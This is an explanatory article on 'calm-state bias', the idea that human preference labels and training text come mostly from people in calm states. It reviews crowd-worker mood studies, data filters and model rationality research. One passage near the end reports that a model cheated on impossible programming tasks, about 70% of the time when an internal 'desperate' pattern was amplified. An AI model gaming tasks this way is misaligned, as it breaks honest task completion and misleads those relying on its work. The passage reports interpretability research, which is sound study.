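# Calm-state bias in human feedback and preference datasets

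## What the claim says and what it depends on

Calm-state bias is a proposed flaw in how AI systems learn what people want. Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments about which of two answers is better, and also draw on surveys and large amounts of text. The claim is that people are calm when they produce most of this material. A system that learns from it would then favour what people want on calm reflection and under-represent what they want in pain, fear, anger, craving or grief.

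Suppose someone writes to a chatbot at night that their heart is racing, their hands are numb and they think they are dying. Later, a paid rater on an ordinary shift reads the message and two candidate replies. One is a full page on panic attacks, with other possible causes and advice on when to call a doctor. The other is a few short lines, with a question about chest pain and an instruction to breathe out slowly. The rater picks the page because it seems more complete. The person who wrote the message might have picked it too, but the rater cannot ask them and is in a very different state.

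### Hot and calm states

The contrast comes from research on decision making. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) calls hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain and drug craving "visceral factors". They feel good or, more often, bad in themselves, and they change how much a person wants some things relative to others. For example, pain makes painkillers more attractive, and anger makes aggression more attractive. A person is in a hot state when a bodily drive or strong emotion of this kind is active and shapes their judgment. Without one, they are in a calm state, which psychologists usually call "cold" or "cool".

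Hot and calm are the ends of a scale. In Loewenstein's account, a slightly sleepy person copes sensibly, for instance by leaving work early. A sleepier person struggles with self-control and may put the alarm clock on the far side of the room. At the extreme, a person hardly decides at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) hold in *The Arithmetic of Emotion* that people are always in some affective state, and they count a neutral mood as one. A calm rater therefore still has a mood, but no drive or emotion strong enough to steer the judgment.

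Loewenstein also distinguished visceral factors from tastes. Tastes are stored information about what a person finds desirable, and they change slowly, through experience and reflection. Visceral factors come and go with circumstances and do not permanently change how the person is disposed to act. On this view, a person who panics at night has the same tastes as they do the next morning but is under temporary pressure. That pressure can still matter to what they should choose. Loewenstein wrote that rational choice has to take visceral factors into account, because it makes sense to eat when hungry and to take painkillers when in pain.

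### Arousal, valence and deliberation

The everyday word "calm" combines three things that can vary separately. Arousal is how agitated or still a person is, valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and deliberation is how slowly and thoroughly the person thinks.

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged words for feelings in a circle, with pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135 and displeasure at 180. Excitement and distress are equally high in arousal but opposite in valence. Low-arousal states also differ in valence. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* describes contentment as pleasant, and lethargy and sadness as unpleasant. Hot states fall in more than one region of the circle. Panic is agitated, but a grieving person may sit still, and a rater who has just had good news may be aroused and cheerful, which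 is neither calm nor similar to panic.

Fear and anger are both agitated, unpleasant emotions, yet they can affect judgment in opposite ways. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment after the September 11 attacks in which a nationally representative sample of Americans read a real news story chosen to provoke either fear or anger. The frightened readers saw more risk in the world and the angry readers saw less. A dataset of frightened people's judgments would therefore be a poor guide to those of angry people.

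A rater's emotional state also doesn't determine how carefully they deliberate. A rater whose pay depends on volume can be calm and still hasty. In the studies that Lerner and colleagues review, people in a good mood relied more on shortcuts, such as the length of a message or the likeability of its source, while people in a bad mood thought more systematically. Anger was an exception, as angry people relied on shortcuts and stereotypes more than sad people did. In some experiments, the extra scrutiny that came with a negative mood worsened anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure.

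*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on the training methods, includes among the common errors in preference data rating longer answers as more helpful and choosing fluent answers that are wrong. A calm rater in a hurry can make both mistakes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Learning "what people want on cool reflection" requires raters to be calm and to reflect, and a calm rater with half a minute per comparison meets only the first condition.

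### Integral and incidental emotion

Västfjäll and colleagues give the example of a person eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving seven-year-old girl. The feeling the photograph causes is integral emotion, because it comes from the thing the person is judging. The good mood from the sunshine is incidental emotion, which comes from something else and may still affect the donation. In the panicked message, the writer's fear is integral when the replies are about the panic. It would be incidental if the same person, still frightened, asked for help with a tax form. The rater can feel both kinds at once, such as unease at reading the message and irritation about an unpaid hour.

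Integral emotion may be useful evidence. Lerner and colleagues cite patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that links emotion and thinking. These patients kept choosing a riskier financial option to the point of bankruptcy, even though they understood it was the worse one. Integral emotion can also cause errors. The same review gives the example of a traveller who is afraid of flying and may drive instead, although driving the same distance carries a much higher risk of death. Incidental emotion is hard to defend as useful evidence. People can sometimes discount it when told its source, but Västfjäll and colleagues report that chronically anxious people kept relying on their mood even then.

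### Reflective and informed preferences

A reflective preference is what a person wants after calm consideration. An informed preference is what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts, which may include what an experience is like. A preference can be reflective without being informed, though people often treat the two as the same. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. This person may care about nature, think the matter over honestly and decide in line with their values, but believe the land is degraded scrub, unaware that endangered species live there.

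With hot states, the missing fact is usually an experience. A healthy patient might think calmly about an upcoming operation and decide to refuse strong painkillers afterwards because they want a clear head. They have read the leaflet and weighed the side effects, but they have never been in severe pain. Their choice may still be right for them, but further reflection would not teach them what severe pain is like. Conversely, someone who has had kidney stones may demand pain relief without any reflection and know exactly what they are asking for.

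### How preference labels change a system's behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) divide into three stages in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. First, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on prompts paired with suitable responses. Second, human raters compare responses, and each comparison yields a preference label, a record of which response the rater judged better. Developers use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses to messages. Training raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Third, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

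If many raters prefer the full page to the few short lines, the reward model learns to give high scores to long, informative replies whenever a message looks panicked, including messages that no rater read. The chatbot then produces more of these replies. Nothing in the process corrects for the raters' state, because the datasets rarely include it. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, researchers can typically see the prompts, the responses and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater identifier, but usually no direct measure of the rater's state.

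The method also assumes that a label expresses a preference the rater really has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dispute this for value-laden questions, where people often construct an answer on the spot. Their signs of a genuine preference include stability over time and across equivalent wordings. A preference that a person has only while panicking would look unstable over time, even if it returned with every panic attack, so filtering a dataset for consistency could remove the judgments at issue here. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They did not measure emotion, so this is evidence only that the verdict depends heavily on whose answers remain.

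Labels come from users as well as paid raters. ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to choose between two responses, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats these choices as probable training data for later reward models. Such choices, like thumbs-up ratings, are in-the-moment feedback, which users give during or just after the interaction, in whatever state they happen to be in.

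Developers can also have a language model, rather than a person, compare responses, often with written principles to apply. Sharma and colleagues add that training now often includes synthetic data generated from model specifications or constitutions, which set out how a system should behave, although human feedback still plays a central role. These methods reduce the direct influence of any one rater's state. They may still introduce a calm-state bias, since people presumably write specifications at a desk with time to think, but this is conjecture.

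### The four premises

Calm-state bias is a systematic difference between a learned model of preferences and the intended target, caused by calm states being over-represented among the people who produced the data. The claim depends on four premises, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. The data come mostly from calm people. To establish this, researchers would have to measure the states of raters, survey respondents and writers while they work, and so find the state mix, meaning the proportions of calm and hot states among them. An office job is weak evidence of a calm mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose paper comes closest to the subject, suspect that raters are under sustained strain. They base this on reports about content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that direct evidence about preference ranking is limited.

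2. Judgments differ between states, and calm raters do not make up the difference. The best evidence would come from experiments in which the same people, or randomly assigned groups, judge the same responses in both states. A comparison of calm people with people who already happen to be panicking would mix up the state with everything else that distinguishes the two groups. The second half of the premise is there because a rater often judges on somebody else's behalf. A calm rater who could predict accurately what a panicking person wants would still give the right label. Psychologists have studied failures of such prediction as the hot-cold empathy gap, the tendency of people in one state to mispredict what they or others would want in the other, though mostly with choices that have nothing to do with chatbots.

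3. The learned model inherits the mix. Part of the support is mathematical: errors in random directions tend to cancel as labels accumulate, whereas a shift in one direction survives the averaging, even when the raters work independently. The size of the effect is a matter for experiment. Researchers could train reward models on the same comparisons with different, known proportions of calm and hot raters and see how far the scores move. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk leave the magnitude in real systems as an open question.

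4. The result departs from the right target. No measurement can settle this alone, because somebody first has to argue for a target. It might be what the panicking person wants now, what they will endorse tomorrow, or what they would want if fully informed. Asking them the next day produces another calm judgment, which favours one of these answers in advance. Data on outcomes, such as whether the person got medical care they needed, become relevant once there is an argument that those outcomes are what counts.

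No known study tests all four premises together. The premises can also fail separately, with different consequences. If raters are strained, their state may still bias their feedback, but this would not be a calm-state bias. If the last premise fails, developers would have no reason to change anything, even if the other three are true.

The proposed remedy is to collect judgments from people in hot states by asking them during real fear or pain, inducing an emotion in volunteers, or giving more weight to in-the-moment feedback. This requires separate evidence that hot-state labels are closer to the target than calm-state labels, and not merely different. Fear induced with a film clip, for example, is unrelated to the message that raters are judging. Real pain avoids that problem but can distort judgment. Loewenstein argued that intense visceral factors narrow attention to relief, to the present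 and to oneself, so a person in severe pain may know better than anyone what the pain is like and still judge badly what will matter to them next week. A fair test would compare a system trained with hot-state labels to one trained without them, using a measure of benefit to users that the researchers chose before collecting the labels.

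## What state annotators and survey respondents are in

Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where people do small paid tasks, such as sorting images or judging whether a review is positive. Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, asked 600 of its workers to report their mood before starting a task. Of these, 74.45% chose a pleasant mood, 22.67% an unpleasant one and 2.88% a neutral one. This gives some support to the premise that preference data come mostly from calm people, although a pleasant mood is not always a calm one.

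### What the mood figures include

The workers chose among cartoon figures showing eight moods and a neutral expression. The scale comes from *Mood measurement with Pick-A-Mood* (Desmet, Vastenburg and Romero, 2016), which classifies the moods by both energy and pleasantness. For their analysis, Qiu and colleagues grouped the moods by pleasantness alone, so their pleasant group includes both excited and calm workers, and their unpleasant group includes both tense and bored ones.

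*Revealing the Role of User Moods in Struggling Search Tasks* (Xu, Zhou and Gadiraju, 2019) used the same scale and kept the energy levels separate. Its 284 participants came from FigureEight, another marketplace for small tasks.

| Mood group | Choices | Workers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic, pleasant | cheerful 95, excited 52 | 147 | 52% |
| Quiet, pleasant | calm 35, relaxed 27 | 62 | 22% |
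| Energetic, unpleasant | tense 16, irritated 4 | 20 | 7% |
| Quiet, unpleasant | sad 19, bored 14 | 33 | 12% |
| Neutral | neutral 22 | 22 | 8% |

About 74% of these workers were in a pleasant mood, almost the same share as on Mechanical Turk. The typical worker was cheerful, and only 12% picked "calm". Adding the relaxed and neutral workers brings that share to 30%.

Cheerfulness alone is not a hot state. The share of the 284 workers who were in a hot state depends on which other moods count. Tense and irritated workers are the clearest candidates, at 7%. Adding the sad workers brings the share to 14%, and adding the excited ones brings it to 32%. All of these figures may be too high, because the workers reported only which mood fitted them and not how strong it was, so a slightly tense worker counts the same as a frightened one.

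These estimates could also be too low. Pick-A-Mood has no picture for pain, hunger or craving, so a worker with toothache has to pick whichever mood comes closest. The scale also measures moods rather than emotions. Xu and colleagues distinguish the two: a mood lasts longer and has no particular object, while an emotion is a response to an event, person or thing. Both studies recorded moods before the work began, so they would not have recorded a rater's distress at reading a message about a dying parent halfway through a session.

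Workers may also have a reason to look cheerful. Edixhoven, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reactions to Rejection in Crowdsourcing Through Self-Reflection*, point out that the person or company posting a task alone decides whether to accept the work. A worker whose work is rejected can lose the payment and access to later tasks, so they might guess that "irritated" is a bad answer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on workers reporting their moods truthfully. They add that earlier studies found the same skew towards pleasant moods, but workers on other tasks have the same reason to look cheerful.

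### Mood and the quality of the work

Workers' moods matter for the claim only if they affect the labels. Qiu and colleagues gave people four kinds of task, either on an ordinary web form or through one of two chatbots. One chatbot was brisk and warned workers they would not be paid if they took longer than 30 minutes, while the other was slower and more polite. In one task, workers looked up a shop's star rating on Google Maps. With the brisk chatbot, workers in pleasant moods got 68.2% right and those in unpleasant moods 46.3%. With the polite one, the figures were 63.3% and 43.1%.

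These gaps are large, but the evidence for them is weak. On the web form, workers in unpleasant moods got 76.1% right at the same task, so a bad mood did not prevent people from doing it well. Each combination of task and interface had 50 workers, of whom perhaps 11 were in an unpleasant mood. Qiu and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between moods for the other three tasks, including judging whether reviews were positive or negative, which is the closest of the four to rating chatbot responses.

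Preference labels rarely have an answer key, so a shift in ratings is more relevant than a drop in accuracy. Xu and colleagues found such a shift when they gave 174 workers hard search questions, such as which bonds certain enzymes break when they cut DNA, and asked them to rate the difficulty from 1 to 100. Workers in unpleasant moods gave higher ratings, and the difference between sad and cheerful workers was significant. Among the 110 workers who had easy questions, mood did not significantly affect the ratings. By analogy, mood might affect preference labels most when neither of two replies is clearly better, but this is conjecture.

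Neither study assigned people to moods at random, so some other difference between the groups might explain the results. For example, a worker with money trouble may be both sad and in a hurry. *Affect and Creative Performance on Crowdsourcing Platforms* reports three experiments on creative tasks in which workers whom the researchers had primed to feel happy did better, while workers who reported feeling happy did worse. Reported mood can therefore correlate with performance in the opposite direction from the mood's actual effect.

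The share of workers in a given mood can differ from the share of labels they produce, so measuring the mix of states in a dataset requires counting labels as well as people. After five compulsory questions, Qiu and colleagues let workers answer up to 45 more for a small bonus. In the review task with the polite chatbot, workers in unpleasant moods answered an average of 10.8 extra questions, compared with 7.2 for those in pleasant moods. This result comes from one of twelve conditions and may not generalise.

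### Who does not take part

Someone having a panic attack is unlikely to open a rating task, and someone with severe kidney pain is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about healthcare. This is an inference from what these tasks require, and the mood studies cannot test it because they include only people who took part. Experience sampling, in which researchers prompt people during the day to ask how they feel, reduces this problem, but people may still ignore prompts when they feel worst. The reports before and after a missed prompt are only weak evidence of how the person felt when it arrived, since a panic attack can begin and end between them.

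People on these platforms also choose when to work. *HealthInsights* (Qiu, Gadiraju and Zheng, 2025) surveyed crowd workers about their health, and 94 of its 148 respondents on Prolific said they worked there for less than an hour a day. Researchers commonly use Prolific for user studies and market research, so its members are survey respondents as much as workers. Someone who logs in for half an hour in the evening can easily skip an evening when they are ill or grieving. By contrast, 110 of the 135 Mechanical Turk respondents worked more than three hours a day, and they were more likely to rely on the platform as their main income, so they have less freedom to wait until they feel better.

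Quality checks remove more people. Qiu and colleagues admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. Xu and colleagues recruited from FigureEight's highest-rated group and dropped 16 people who entered no searches or did not finish. The *HealthInsights* survey included questions with the instruction to select "Strongly Agree" and excluded anyone who missed one. These are sensible precautions against careless work, but they could also unintentionally remove people in hot states, because someone who is frightened or in pain is presumably more likely to miss an instruction or give up halfway.

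*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning Using a Mood and Fatigue-Aware Recommender System* (Mortágua, 2025) proposes a deliberate filter of this kind. The system ranks available annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and assigns each item to the best-placed person. This reduced labelling errors in tests, but the annotators were simulated, with moods and fatigue set from earlier research, so the result cannot show what real annotators feel or how much it affects their labels. The idea makes sense for objective tasks, such as recognising a handwritten digit. If developers used it for preference labels, they would be selecting raters by state, and any preference that people have only in a bad state would become rarer in the data.

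The rating task itself is another filter. A rater who reads the message from the person with numb hands and a racing heart is not having the panic attack. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference tasks may ask for rankings by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. These criteria call for an assessment, not a report of what the rater wants right now. A rater who feels a surge of fear at the message may rightly set it aside and check whether the advice is correct. Even an upset rater can therefore give a detached label, and a mood scale measures only the rater's state, not the point of view from which they judge.

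Agreement checks come last, after labeling. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three people label each of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The researchers kept the majority label when two of the three agreed, and left the tweet out of the final classification data when all three differed. Suppose two of three raters prefer the long page on panic attacks, and the third, who had a panic attack last night and is still shaken, prefers the short reply. A majority rule would discard the third rater's preference. It also doesn't protect against a state all three share, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, because raters who are all exhausted may still agree with each other.

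### Evidence of strain

These filters all select for people who are well enough to work, but they can still be under considerable strain. The strongest evidence concerns content moderators, who check posts against a platform's rules, and safety labellers, who mark harmful material so that AI systems can learn to avoid it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite public reports of repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, insecure contracts, little mental health support and pressure to continue while distressed. Research reviewed in *HealthInsights* also links content moderation to emotional exhaustion, even when the posts are merely rude.

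Workers on general platforms report problems too. In *HealthInsights*, Mechanical Turk workers reported significantly worse mental health than Prolific workers, but better physical health. Qiu, Gadiraju and Zheng note that people commonly use Mechanical Turk to label large batches of data. They asked how often workers felt nervous, calm and peaceful, downhearted or worn out while completing tasks, which is close to the evidence the first premise needs. But the answers describe a person's work in general, not their state when they gave a particular label. Workers on both platforms also reported discomfort in the neck, shoulders and back, though this is far from severe pain.

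Pay adds to the strain. Edixhoven and colleagues describe workers who struggle to earn the minimum wage and who react with negative emotions when a requester rejects their work. In an experiment with 460 Mechanical Turk workers, they found that rejected workers felt better if they had first answered questions about how they had done the task. A rejection comes after the worker has submitted the labels, so the emotion it causes cannot affect those labels, but it could carry over to the next job as incidental emotion.

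Fatigue is harder to see. In a study by Abdulmumin and colleagues, agreement among three student annotators fell from 92 in the first batch of tweets to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 means complete agreement and zero means no more than chance. The annotators, especially two of them, also gave the same label several times in a row more often, as one would expect from people who had stopped paying close attention. The later batches coincided with deadlines, tests and the end of the semester.

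The study did not measure how tired the students were, so it can't show whether fatigue made them careless. They did speed up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but speed had no clear relation to agreement. Agreement was almost perfect, at 98, when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, compared with 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The early batches were also the ones they finished close together, so the effects of fatigue and scheduling are hard to separate. The study shows that label quality can change over a few weeks even with the same people and instructions, and changes in the annotators' state are one possible reason.

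A rater under strain is still in a different position from the user. A rater who has read about self-harm all morning before reaching the message about the racing heart may be numb, sad or impatient for a break, while the person who wrote it is terrified of dying within minutes. A short reply would let the rater finish sooner, but its benefit to the user is finding out what to do. If the rater picks the short reply because it is less work to read, the label matches what the panicking user might want only by coincidence. The same rater would choose wrongly when a frightened user needs a full explanation.

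A dataset could therefore come largely from tired and unhappy people and still contain almost nothing from people in acute fear, pain or craving.

### Labels from AI systems

When a language model compares the responses, no human rater is hungry, in pain or tired at the end of a shift. A developer can run the model at any hour without the kind of decline that Abdulmumin and colleagues saw over several weeks. But the model learned from people what a good answer is, and if calm raters taught it that the full page is the better reply to a panicked message, it will probably repeat that judgment across millions of comparisons. "Calm" describes this kind of labeller poorly, so the first premise has to be about the people whose judgments and writing trained it.

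Using a single model as the annotator can also narrow the range of states represented in the labels. A hundred human raters will include a few who slept badly and perhaps one who had a panic attack last week, but one model with one set of instructions has no such variation. A developer could tell the model to judge as a panicking person would, but its answer would be a prediction based on what its training data contained about panic. The only direct check would be to compare that answer with judgments from people who are panicking, which the dataset lacked to begin with.

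### People who label preference data

No known study has measured people's state while they rank chatbot responses. In the closest work, from 2025 and 2026, Mortágua simulated her annotators, *HealthInsights* covered crowd workers in general, and Abdulmumin and colleagues studied labels for the tone of tweets.

Results from crowd workers may not apply to people employed by data vendors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that developers often obtain preference labels through outside vendors, whose teams can share schedules, rules and material. A freelancer who feels awful can stop working, while an employee on a shift may have to carry on, so selection by state is probably weaker among employees. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also describe two ways distress could reach these workers. The same people might switch between safety labelling and preference ranking and carry the strain over, or the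 prompts they rank might concern suicide, abuse or violence. Public sources rarely report how much the safety and preference workforces overlap, who receives which tasks or what a rater has read before.

The best-supported part of the premise is that labels from people in the middle of a panic attack, severe pain or drug withdrawal are probably rare, because such people could hardly do the work. It is much less certain that the remaining labels come from calm people. Crowd workers mostly describe themselves as cheerful, but some annotators work under documented strain, and the proportion of preference raters who are calm is unknown.

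Measuring raters' states would not be difficult in principle. A vendor could ask raters at random points in a shift how agitated, tired or upset they are and whether they are in pain, and store the answers with the labels from those minutes. Pick-A-Mood shows that part of this can take a single click. Raters would need to know that they could not lose work by answering honestly, since otherwise they might say they feel fine when they don't.

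## What state training text is written in

Language models first learn about people during pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, news articles, forum threads and other web pages. Anyone with a phone can write a post, so someone whose heart is racing at night could ask strangers on a health forum for help while it is happening, and a developer could later collect that post as training data. Paid raters, who compare the model's answers only after pretraining, have to be well enough to work through a rating task.

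The premise that the data come mostly from calm people is weakest for text, because people in hot states can write too, and strong feelings make some people write more. There is still a reasonable case that most text is written in calmer moments, though some steps in that argument have little evidence.

### Writing after the event

People usually write about an intense experience once it is over. Someone passing a kidney stone can barely hold a phone, but may describe the night in a blog post a week later. Memoirs, news reports and most reviews also describe things that have already happened. This is an inference from what writing requires, since no known study has measured how soon after an event people wrote the text in a training corpus.

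Someone who writes about pain or craving after it has passed has to rely on memory. Loewenstein argued in *Out of Control* that people remember images, words and meanings much better than bodily sensations. A former smoker may remember walking to the shop at midnight and turning back, without feeling any of the craving again. Their account can be accurate even though they no longer want a cigarette. This probably applies less to some emotions than to pain or craving, since someone who writes about a parent's death may grieve again as they write.

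Writing may also calm people down. In *Putting Feelings Into Words*, a brain-imaging study, Lieberman (2007) showed people pictures of emotional faces. In some trials they chose a word for the emotion, and in others a second face with the same emotion. Compared with other ways of processing the pictures, choosing a word reduced activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, when the images were negative. If describing one's own fear has the same effect, a person could finish a post calmer than they started it. But the participants were naming the emotions of strangers in photographs, and a weaker brain response doesn't necessarily change what someone wants. The result also doesn't rule out that a person writing an angry post becomes angrier as they type.

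Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, point out that blog posts, news articles and books go through rounds of editing that remove mistakes and faulty reasoning. They suggest that this could make language models inaccurate about how people behave, but they did not test the idea. Editing doesn't necessarily remove emotion, and it may make a memoir about grief more moving, but the person revising a passage is rarely in the state it describes.

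Developers also discard much of the text they collect. C4, a widely used collection of web pages built by Google researchers, excludes every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities and keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. These rules would remove an angry post with one listed swear word, as well as the line "cant breathe pls help". FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024, is more selective. Its developers had a language model grade a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier on the grades and kept pages that scored at least 3. This filter would probably keep a textbook chapter on panic attacks and remove a post from someone having one.

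These rules probably affect some emotions more than others, even though they do not target emotion. People swear more in anger than in grief, so an obscenity filter should remove more angry text than sad text. Companies rarely publish the filters for their leading chatbots in this much detail, so it is unclear how much emotional text their models learn from.

### Text from people who are upset

Online reviews show how strong reactions can lead to more text. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected over 280 million reviews from 25 major platforms. Most ratings were at the positive end of the scale, some were at the negative end and few were in the middle. Using experiments and surveys, they confirmed that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review, and that this is an important cause of the pattern.

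This selection works against calm-state bias, because strong reactions are more common in the reviews than among customers as a whole. However, a reviewer with an extreme opinion isn't necessarily in a hot state while writing. Someone can calmly give a vacuum cleaner five stars, and a furious customer may calm down before writing a one-star review a few days later.

Social media can encourage people to express moral outrage, a hot emotion. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, and ran two experiments with 240 participants. They found that people who received positive feedback for expressing outrage became more likely to express it again. According to a British Psychological Society summary, people with politically moderate networks were particularly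 sensitive to likes and shares.

In a later study, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users in real time how outraged they were and had other people judge the same users' outrage from their messages. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the users themselves reported. A collection of furious posts may therefore come from people who are less furious than they sound. A language model trained only on such posts could learn a lot about how outraged people write and still overestimate how outraged they are.

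Fiction separates the tone of a text from its author's state even further. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, note that a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a model predicting the story benefits from representing the character's emotion. They also note that pretraining text contains a vast range of emotional expression, some of it dysfunctional. Hot states are therefore well represented as a subject. But a novelist may be calm while writing a scene of panic, and the character's choices then show what the novelist thinks a panicking person would do.

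The most direct evidence would come from people who write during a crisis to get help. Recovery forums contain posts from people resisting a craving as they type, and crisis services hold live chats with people in acute distress. The forum posts are often public, while confidentiality should keep most of the chats out of training data. People may also message chatbots during a panic attack, and some developers train on user conversations. There is no known estimate of how much of a current training corpus comes from people in these situations.

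Even a large amount of such text would leave a gap, because in a forum thread the panicking person usually writes the question and calmer people write the answers. A model trained on the thread learns both sides, but as an assistant it has to write the answer, so it would be relying on what calmer people thought a frightened person needed. Some threads also include a follow-up from the person who asked, such as "the breathing helped, the links just scared me more", which is much closer to a preference label from someone in the hot state. Many people never post a follow-up, and those who do may write it the next morning, when they are no longer panicking.

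The premise that training text is mostly written by calm people is more convincing for some states than for others. Outrage is common in online text, at least in tone. Severe pain makes writing difficult, and panic may last only minutes, so text written during either is probably scarcer than text about them.

### How rational models expect people to be

If most text makes people look more composed than they are, models trained on it might expect people to behave more sensibly than they do. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this with choices between gambles. Suppose a person can take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average (its expected value), so someone who cares only about the average should take it, but many people take the $5.

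Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems of this type from an existing dataset. At least 15 people had answered each one. They asked five models to reason step by step and then predict what people would choose. The table compares the predictions with the option that had the higher expected value and with people's real choices. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Predictions from | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's real choices |
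|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated only 0.48 with which option had the higher expected value, but GPT-4o predicted that they would follow expected value almost perfectly. It predicted their choices no better than Llama-3-70B did. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human choices.

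People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, the models judged how strongly each of 47 choices between sets of sweets suggested that the person choosing liked one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the ranking from human participants in an earlier experiment, and both were close to the ranking that results from assuming the chooser was rational. The models may therefore have learned how people expect others to act, which can differ from how they do act.

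These models are now old, but some newer ones make the same kind of error. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* describes an experiment in which models including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick played a number-guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expected the same of everyone else would all pick zero, but real people usually pick higher numbers. The models overestimated how strategically their human opponents would think.

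None of this shows that models expect people to be calm. The people choosing between the gambles were in an ordinary experiment and were probably calm, yet their choices still departed from the arithmetic and the models misjudged them. The error may also have nothing to do with writers' emotions. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models reproduce the solutions to well-known games from textbooks, exam answers and online explanations. If so, a corpus written by angry people would lead to the same error as long as it included those solutions. Teo proposes tests that could separate this explanation from others but does not report results.

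A closer test is whether models can reproduce how a hot state changes a choice. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers. Without any emotional instruction, it chose between gambles almost entirely by expected value. When told that it was mildly afraid, it never gambled, however good the odds. Fear does make people more cautious, but the model greatly exaggerated the effect. Sadness shifted its choices in the wrong direction. Sad people tend to be less averse to unknown odds than usual, but the model became slightly more averse to them when told to be sad.

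The researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly, without mentioning an emotion in the prompt. Inducing fear this way made the model more cautious but still willing to take a good enough gamble, as people are, though the effects were smaller and less reliable. The model's internal activity may therefore contain more realistic information about fear than the model uses when told to act afraid. If a developer told a model to rate answers like a panicking person, the ratings could be a caricature. The test used the model's own choices rather than its predictions about people, and results from one small model may not apply to larger ones.

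In a related finding, larger and more recent models shift their choices in the same direction as people, but often without the same changes in how they weigh quality and price. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between a standard and a premium version of a product. When the prompt described the purchase as a treat or used a similar cue, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version as when the prompt described a practical purchase. People also choose the premium version more often after such cues, because they give more weight to quality and less to price. In the ten models where Sun and colleagues could measure these weights, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes.

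A model could make the same kind of error about a hot state, although wanting a treat is not one. It might correctly predict that someone in severe pain wants relief, but wrongly predict how much drowsiness they would accept in return.

### Emotion representations before and after post-training

After pretraining, developers train the model further to act as an assistant. This phase, called post-training, includes learning from preference labels. If calm raters made models more restrained, comparing the same model before and after post-training might show the change. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic made this comparison with the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

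Researchers had a language model write short stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions to get an emotion vector, a pattern of activity that represents the idea of that emotion. These patterns affect what the model does. In one set of programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the model cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers weakened the "desperate" pattern and in about 70% when they strengthened it.

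The researchers then gave neutral and emotionally charged prompts to the model before and after post-training, and measured the patterns just before each reply. After post-training, "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" were more active, while "playful", "exuberant", "spiteful", "enthusiastic" and "obstinate" were less active. The shift was towards less agitated and less pleasant emotions. The changes were similar for neutral and charged prompts, with a correlation of 0.90, though somewhat larger for the charged ones.

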